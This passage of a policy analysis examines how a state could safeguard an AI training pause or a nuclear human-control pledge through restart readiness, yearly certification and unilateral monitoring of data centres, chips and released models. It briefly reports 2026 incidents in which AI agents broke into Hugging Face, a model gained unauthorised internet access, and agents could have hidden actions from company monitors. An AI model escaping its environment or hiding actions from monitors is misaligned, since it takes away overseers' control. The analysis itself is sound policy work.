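A state that agreed to pause AI development could not rely on its laboratories' lead, as Bessent wants to. It would need another way to protect itself if its rival cheated or the agreement collapsed. The test-ban safeguards suggest what to keep: some permitted research (A), skilled people and their equipment (B), and the ability to resume (C). They also suggest a regular certification, like the yearly assessment of warheads. For two AI pledges, these might look as follows:

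| | Human control over nuclear use | Pause on training above a set size | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | Studies of how AI warning and planning tools fail | Safety research, and training below the limit | Published proposals for the pause; otherwise inferred from the test ban |
| B: people and equipment | Officers who can judge without AI; independent testers | Engineers, computing power, public evaluation bodies | Published proposals for evaluation bodies; otherwise inferred |
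| C: ability to resume | Practice in working without AI | Preserved models, reserved chips, legal authority, a rehearsed restart within a stated number of days | Inferred |
| Certification | Yearly finding, with dissents, on whether people still decide | Yearly finding, with dissents, on whether the pause still serves security | Inferred, though one published proposal comes close |

### Keeping people able to decide on nuclear use

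The United States and China gave up very little in their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Both may still use AI to analyse intelligence, warn of an attack or draft options for their leaders. War on the Rocks argues that such uses are risky even if no machine gives the order. An AI system might report an attack that isn't happening, and some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tend to favour nuclear options in simulated crises.

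Under Safeguard A, the state would therefore fund research into how these tools fail, which the pledge does not restrict. Under Safeguard B, it would train officers to check a warning without AI and let testers from outside the command examine the classified systems.

Safeguard C is harder to apply to AI. Under the test ban, it meant staying ready to resume the banned tests. Under an AI pledge, the equivalent would be keeping an automatic launch system on stand-by, which a rival could hardly distinguish from a violation. Such a system would also be a poor defense against a rival whose forces act faster than people can decide. Submarine-based missiles are a better defense, because a country that can still retaliate after an attack does not have to decide in minutes. Instead of keeping an automatic system ready, the state would do better to rehearse working manually for times when its AI tools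 are wrong or switched off.

In a hypothetical example, testers feed a false AI warning into each of ten drills, and the officers on duty reject it nine times. If they reject it only six times the next year, they are coming to rely on the machine, as Liao feared. The yearly finding could report that decline, and a tester who thought the drills were too easy could say so in a dissent.

### What a pause would leave running

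A state would give up far more under a pause on large training runs, which is usually a cap on the computation used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a cap for the United States and China. The two countries would start with transparency measures and phase in the full agreement.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models below a cap. The state therefore has to decide how much of that work to permit under Safeguard A. Research on algorithms would serve the same role as underground testing did in 1963, keeping experts in practice and reassuring sceptics while the competition continued in another form. The 2025 proposal restricts research that advances the most capable AI, but permits medium-scale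 training with approved methods.

Safety research is probably a better choice. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop improving their AI but keep making it safer. In the paper's worked example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. This rises to 25.5 months if each verifies that the other is doing the same amount of safety research, because the pause then removes more risk and cheating becomes less tempting.

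The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also builds its plan around safety work. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s with AI about as capable as the best human experts. They would then use those systems, inside guarded data centres, to work on making later ones safe.

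Safety research might not preserve the skill of running a very large training job, though, since some faults appear only when many chips work together. Methods that work on small models may also work less well on large ones, and nobody would find out until large training runs resumed, as happened to the weapons designers Foster described.

Under Safeguard B, customers would pay for most of the engineers and chips, because companies could keep selling their existing models. Specialists in large training runs are the likely exception. They might move to a country outside the pledge, so the state might have to pay for their work directly, as it does at the weapons laboratories. The Fogbank episode suggests that AI laboratories should also preserve their code, data, settings and notes on what went wrong while the people who understand them are still there.

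Published proposals cover evaluation in more detail. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project develop ways of verifying AI treaties, partly through a defence contract with the chip designer Nvidia, to keep open the option of turning from a race to an agreement. Either measure would give the government its own experts. It would need them to judge whether its companies could really restart, because a company that hoped for public money might overstate or understate its ability to do so.

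### A restart within a stated number of days

A state needs a way to restart even if nobody cheats. *Introducing Plan A* treats the collapse of the agreement as the biggest risk of going slowly, and points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. From the test-ban record, Safeguard C for a pause would have four parts:

- Preserved models: Laboratories would store their most advanced models, including partly trained ones, so that a restart did not begin from nothing. They would have to guard the files well, since a thief would get the same head start.
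- Reserved chips: Companies could use these for customers in the meantime and hand them over on demand. The Atomic Energy Commission lent out its test buildings in Hawaii on similar terms.
- Legal authority: A law would settle in advance who can order a restart, which contracts and permits the order overrides, and which safety rules still apply. The official restart time for a nuclear test assumes that someone has already dealt with such obstacles.
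- A rehearsal: Once a year, engineers would assemble the chips, load a preserved model, train it briefly within the cap and stop. The government would report how many days this took.

A stated number of days would leave less room for slippage than the Chiefs' undefined "promptly" did.

Reserved chips save the time it takes to build a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading facility so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. He recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, so that its members could stay ahead of an outsider that had just acquired enough chips and started building. But a state would have to wait out the notice period before restarting, however well prepared its engineers were. It could avoid the wait only if the pledge let it resume at once after a violation, as Kennedy's letter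 implied for the test ban.

### How far a violator could get

The right number of days depends on how much a violator could gain before the other side was running again. Suppose one country breaks a pause and returns to its old pace while its rival stands still. The rival has to detect the violation, decide what to do and restart. If AI capability doubles at regular intervals, the violator's lead grows by a factor of

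2^((detection lag + decision time + restart time) / doubling time)

One common measure of capability is the length of task that AI can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit in California that evaluates AI models, tracks this measure. Anthropic gave a doubling time of roughly four months in its June 2026 report *When AI Builds Itself*. At that pace, with all lags in months:

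| Detection lag | Decision time | Restart time | Lead grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 (Finke's notice period) | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 36 (as for a simple nuclear test) | 512 |

Cutting a month from a state's restart time has the same effect as cutting a month from the time it takes to detect a rival's violation. But a state can shorten its restart without learning anything new about its rival, whereas faster detection depends on better monitoring.

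*AI Action Plan* (2024) uses a similar idea, the "AI breakout timeline", which it defines as the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch to match the most advanced one. It gives the example of rules meant to keep that time at 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Regulators would adjust the target to the warning time that contingency planners needed.

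A violator that starts behind could take the lead if it cheats for long enough before the other side restarts. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On that assumption, China would still be about a month behind if it cheated for six months before the United States restarted, but ahead if it cheated for eight.

Gan's model makes this more realistic by including what a country learns from the leader and the growth of computing power. In his example, the country that is behind initially gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it catches up, so a country six months behind needs 12 months to draw level. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months for a violator that starts after one year and 5.7 months for one that starts after two. A total lag of six months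 would be short enough at the start but too long by the end of the second year, so the permitted number of days would have to shrink as the pause went on. In the same example, each month of restart time shortens the agreement by about four months.

Gan chose the values the two governments place on winning and surviving, and says no evidence guides those choices. He also assumes that a country loses something decisive as soon as its rival passes it. In his calibration, if the leading country waited out the full 36-month pause while its rival cheated, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts.

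The simpler formula is also limited, because it measures task length rather than military power. A model that can complete tasks 2.8 times as long does not make an army 2.8 times as strong, and armed forces take time to adopt new tools.

Secrecy would also slow a violator down. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A contributor to *Additional research for Plan A* points out that a secret project could still pick up new algorithms from elsewhere, but not computing power. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. On that assumption, a project with the remaining 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would move at about an eighth of the old pace, and in six months its lead would grow by a factor of about 1.1 instead of 2.8. A country that secretly used its declared data centres could go faster, but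 inspectors would be more likely to notice.

Progress might also speed up. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the doubling time fell to two months, a total lag of six months would multiply the lead by eight. The figure of 512 shows why a restart time borrowed from nuclear testing would be useless for AI. It is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether progress would continue for nine more doublings.

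### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence on restart time comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both interrupted parts of their training in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training exercises for several weeks. Most had resumed by 31 August, though some still awaited human review, as Dey reported in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*.

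In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed test environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then.

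OpenAI spent its 11 days on repairs and did not have to reassemble its people and chips, so its restart time, counted from the decision to resume, may have been close to zero. A target of half a month therefore looks feasible, at least after a short pause in which the staff stay on the payroll and the equipment keeps running. The decline in readiness for atmospheric tests suggests that restarting would be harder after a pause of several years.

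OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A state that required an independent check before a restart would take longer to resume. Training may also be slower once it resumes. Fortune reported that OpenAI expected its new controls in August to increase the computing needs of parts of its training by an average of 20 per cent.

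### Pausing only while ahead

Fear of competitors limits how long a company will wait. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that under the revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The rule did not stop Anthropic from delaying its model in November, even though Amodei said American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If its rivals' models kept doubling in capability every four months, they would gain about 30 per cent in six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial, but he rejects a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

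A leading state could adopt the same condition and start without waiting for an agreement. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race at full speed carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause cuts this to 29 per cent if the leader pauses alone and to 27 per cent if the pause is mutual. But after 12 months the leader has used up its lead and can't safely keep pausing alone, whereas a mutual pause can continue. The percentages depend on an assumed level of danger, so the comparison is more useful than the exact figures.

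The condition cannot produce a mutual pause, because only one of two countries can be ahead and the other would never have to stop. The size of the lead is also uncertain. Finke's figure is well below President Trump's, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. In a mutual pledge, a state could instead use its lead to decide when to review the agreement. If a rival could catch up in less time than the state's own total lag, the state would demand faster inspections, shorten its restart or leave. China has no lead to protect and would need different grounds for a review, such as evidence that American laboratories were advancing in secret.

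### A yearly finding

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but not why its rival should stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. A yearly certification would make a government explain why it should stay, in public or at least to Congress.

The heads of defence, intelligence and the public evaluation body could sign the finding. It would include the number of days the last rehearsal took, how long a violation might go undetected, the size of the country's lead and the results of the permitted safety research. Company executives could give evidence, but some would profit if the pause ended. Analysts who disagreed would send their dissents straight to Congress, whereas the warhead laboratories' review teams send theirs to their own director.

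The closest published equivalent is Finke's proposal for a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Finke reviewed a range of arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He also considers making any relaxation depend on a council of experts, but warns that governments may weigh the risks differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment and less about rogue AI. A national finding lets each government judge for itself, but two governments could then draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

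If a violator kept its old pace, with its models' task length doubling every four months, that length could grow eightfold between one yearly finding and the next. Officials would therefore need a duty to report immediately if a rehearsal failed or signs of cheating appeared. They could also decide faster if they agreed beforehand how sure they had to be before acting.

### Whether a ready restart keeps the race going

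A country with stored models, reserved chips and a practised crew would look ready to race as soon as the pause ended, and its rival might conclude that it had never meant to stop. Companies already face this kind of suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after it had reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Finke sees a related problem with a fixed end date, because developers who expect the pause to lapse could use it to prepare to speed up.

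Even if both countries were sincere, they could shorten the agreement by continuing to add chips to their reserves. In Gan's model, the time available to respond to a violation shrinks because computing power keeps growing during the pause. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would hold for only 10.9 months instead of 18.9.

Supporters of staying ready to restart development can reply that the pause would be less likely to last without that readiness. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating at the start, but only if the other country would respond by resuming development. A country that had lost the ability to resume could detect a violation and still have no good response.

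The reply is weaker if a race would be extremely dangerous. At the level of danger in Gan's scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because joining the race would be worse. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. So the people who fear AI most have the least reason to rely on the threat of a restart as a deterrent. They would need other penalties, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

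The two countries could reduce suspicion by keeping fixed, equal reserves of chips in data centres open to each other's inspectors. They could give notice of rehearsals and limit them to models that existed when the pause began. A country that wanted to cheat would gain little from such a reserve, because its rival would be watching the chips.

The objection applies most to research on algorithms, which advances the technology. Laboratories would probably fight hardest to keep that research, much as the Chiefs put underground testing first on their list. Preserved models and a law on who may order a restart do not advance the technology, and a fixed reserve of chips adds little if companies would own the chips anyway.

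## What a state would monitor under an AI pledge

The ability to restart AI development within weeks is of little use to a state that doesn't know its rival has cheated. The AI counterpart of Safeguard D would therefore fund unilateral monitoring by satellites, investigators, software testers and spies. The United States already monitors China in most of these ways, though largely to enforce its chip controls and assess the competition.

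### Data centres and their power supply

A large data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is visible in satellite images. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) work out how small a site must be to look like any other building. They measure computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 needs chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit into a shipping container. In a test they cite, Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones.

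Electricity records could narrow the search for data centers, but a foreign utility would have to provide them. A steady load of 10 megawatts might also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine instead of a data center.

Satellites can give early warning, because a large site takes months to build and analysts may notice it before anyone trains a model there. Finding a finished site is harder. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that this is true even on the seabed, where analysts could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and track the ships that lay power cables. It considers an ordinary industrial building an easier place to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site. Satellite images also don't show what the chips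 in a known building are computing.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the pledge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap a training run at 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would allow 10²⁷. Suppose each H100-equivalent performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the chip's rated speed. A hidden site would then reach the cap after:

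| Size of hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the lowest cap in a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Unilateral monitoring would work much better for the highest cap, because only a very large site could break it within a year. But that cap also permits far more progress. As algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the cap, and satellites would become less useful.

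### Chip sales and smuggling

Counting a rival's chips gives a rough limit on how much computing power it could be hiding. Analysts add up the chips a country buys legally, makes itself, smuggles in and rents abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. In a separate analysis for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino started from the computing power that Chinese models need and reached almost the same total, though he warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

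Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from a rival's official declarations. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. The estimates are based on indictments and press investigations. In one case, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, and Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

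This method is slow. Epoch published its figures for the end of 2025 in April 2026, and a criminal case can take much longer to become public. The method also depends on smugglers getting caught. Epoch assumes that investigators and reporters uncover between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, and the lower rate would imply eight times as much smuggling as the higher one. One indictment, of employees of the server maker Supermicro, helped raise ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

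ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total AI computing power has a range 3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough to fill thirty sites of 100,000 each. A count this uncertain can't confirm that a rival has a secret reserve, only that it might. The most uncertain part is the chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million. The United States could narrow that uncertainty without China's help by requiring American cloud companies to identify their customers.

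### Locating individual chips

American manufacturers could also add a location check to the chips they export. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version that times messages. A trusted server at a known place contacts the chip, which signs its reply with a unique cryptographic key. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Singapore and the chip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

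The check takes a fraction of a second but is imprecise. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that the reply passes through the operator's computer and the internet, which add irregular delays, so the server has to allow extra time. Every extra 5 milliseconds adds 500 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. Nvidia also offers software that reports on a chip's status, but the operator can switch it off.

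The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks on exported AI chips, though Infobae reports that site inspections or sworn statements would also satisfy it. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to include it in the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry association had called the requirements potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them.

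Even a perfect location check would miss much of China's computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have themselves produced about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese customer rents would correctly report that it is in Malaysia. If a smuggled chip stopped replying, officials would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

### Tests of a rival's released models

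Testers can measure how capable a rival's model is once it is released. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas the developer's own results implied a gap of about two months. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can choose which results to report, and a model's training data may include public test questions.

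Governments can test a new AI model quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and claimed that it came close to the best American models, according to The Indian Express's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared about a week later. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested how well the model could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

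Estimates of the overall gap vary. The UK institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported estimates of up to nine months in late November. Under a pause, the gap would limit how long a violation could safely go undetected.

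Tests cannot reveal a model that a rival keeps secret, and a state that broke a pause would have good reason to hide what it built. Test results therefore show only the least that a rival can do. Testing would also become harder if Chinese companies stopped releasing their models for download. CAISI could run DeepSeek's downloadable model itself, on cloud-based chips. If it had to use the developer's online service, the developer could see the questions and change the model between tests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint November report that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. A serious testing programme would need new private tests each year, plenty of chips, and people who know how to look for hidden behaviour.

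### Published research

Chinese companies also publish much about their methods. Moonshot says design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as its predecessor. If that gain carries over to other models, a site with 10,000 chips could do work that used to take 25,000, and analysts would have to look for smaller sites.

Following this research costs little more than the salaries of people who understand both the field and the language. But papers appear after the work is done, and companies choose what to include. Companies can also stop publishing, which might indicate secret work but could be explained equally well by commercial secrecy. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American observers often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities.

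A pledge to limit research itself would be especially hard to check from outside, because small experiments need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring laboratories that a state has declared.

### Intelligence from people

Spies, defectors and whistleblowers can explain what a project is for, which satellites can't show. They may also help with sites too small to recognise by satellite. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a rival that spreads a training run over tens of thousands of small installations. Technicians would have to visit each one, and the organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet.

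Suppose a secret AI project employs 5,000 people, and each has an independent one-in-5,000 chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that somebody reveals it within the year is about 63 per cent. But fear or loyalty can keep a whole workforce silent for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could be ready in less than a year to collect human intelligence on AI. Governments would have to pay for safe ways to make contact, for resettling defectors, and for specialists who can tell whether a source is lying or mistaken.

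### What would need the rival's consent

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI. National intelligence is the only one they say may be feasible unilaterally. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need little new technology, but inspectors could hardly interview a rival's engineers without its government's permission. Most of the others would require access to the rival's data centres:

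- security features inside the chips that record what they compute
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use

These methods would show what a known data centre is doing, which is the largest gap in what a state can monitor on its own, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart estimated in June 2025 that timed location checks were two to four years away. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable within a few years.

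A state can pay for that research before any agreement exists, much as the United States studied hidden explosions in Nevada. It could also test the equipment in its own data centres, so that negotiators could offer equipment that works.

### Which pledges monitoring can support

Unilateral monitoring is most useful for a pause with a high cap, because a violator would need a very large site, many chips and a large staff. It is also of some use for the incident channel. If a Chinese AI system broke into an American company, Washington could use the victim's records to check whether Beijing had reported the incident. War on the Rocks notes that departures from expected behaviour can serve as early warning. But an accident inside a Chinese laboratory might leave no trace outsiders could find.

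Keeping a promise to have humans control weapons leaves almost no evidence outside the command system. Satellites can detect a missile being moved, but not whether a person approved the order. Analysts could time a rival's reactions during military exercises, but an officer who immediately approves every recommendation would look much like a machine acting alone. A government could also keep its promise for years, then change the software to remove human control on the first day of a war.

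The state would do better to assume that its rival will break the promise of human control, and to rely on forces that can survive an attack and commanders who can work without AI. Officials could measure how long the country's leaders could wait after a warning without losing the ability to retaliate. If that time fell from hours to minutes, relying on the promise would have become more dangerous, whether or not the rival was keeping it.

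### Commitments with measurable terms

An AI commitment could set a target for monitoring, which the Chiefs' request for better monitoring did not. For a pause with a high cap, the target might be an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents within three months of its first training run. With another month to decide and two to restart, the total would be six months, slightly less than the seven-month American lead that Finke assumes.

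Officials could check the target with blind trials. They would choose new commercial data centres in allied countries, keep the locations from the analysts, and record how long the analysts took to find them. The results would somewhat overstate how quickly analysts could find a hidden site, because nobody would have tried to conceal these data centres.

Tests of released models need a separate deadline. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). Assessing Kimi K3 took about a week, and 72 hours may allow only a first look. A fuller assessment could follow within a month.

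One analytic unit should bring together the people who study satellite images, trace chips, test models, read Chinese research and handle human sources. Congress could set a minimum number of staff and count how many posts are filled, to avoid a shortage like the one of seismologists that existed by 2009. A few analysts should have the job of looking for an innocent explanation for each suspicious site.

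The unit would report to Congress every year on the largest site a rival could probably hide, the estimated number of its chips, how far its models trail and the results of the blind trials. The report could follow the format of the House committee's report on Chinese models, with public findings and a classified annex. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough and got no clear answer. Requiring the yearly report to state that figure in advance would make it harder for officials to keep raising it as new evidence came in.

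The state also needs a rule for evidence that proves nothing by itself, like the tremor near Lop Nur. Suppose officials start by thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a secret site. They then find a clue that is four times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't. The probability rises to 31 per cent. A second independent clue of the same strength takes it to 64 per cent, and a third to 88. The rule could tie responses to these levels:

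- At 30 per cent, the government tells congressional leaders and asks the rival for an explanation within 30 days.
- At 50 per cent, it assembles the people and chips for a restart, which it can still call off.
- At 67 per cent, it resumes the development it had paused.

The last threshold follows from a judgment that wrongly ending the pause would be twice as bad as missing a violation. Someone who considered the two mistakes equally bad would end the pause at 50 per cent. The percentages would be partly guesswork, and clues are often less independent than they look. If a single informant told analysts where to point the satellite and what they would see there, the photograph adds less evidence than it seems to.

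Analysts can estimate the probability, but elected leaders should set the thresholds. An essay in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about the 1963 test-ban talks, where the number of inspections each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept. Leaders should choose their thresholds before any evidence arrives, while they don't know which policy it will favour. The exact figures should go in the classified annex, because a rival that knew them could try to stay just below them.
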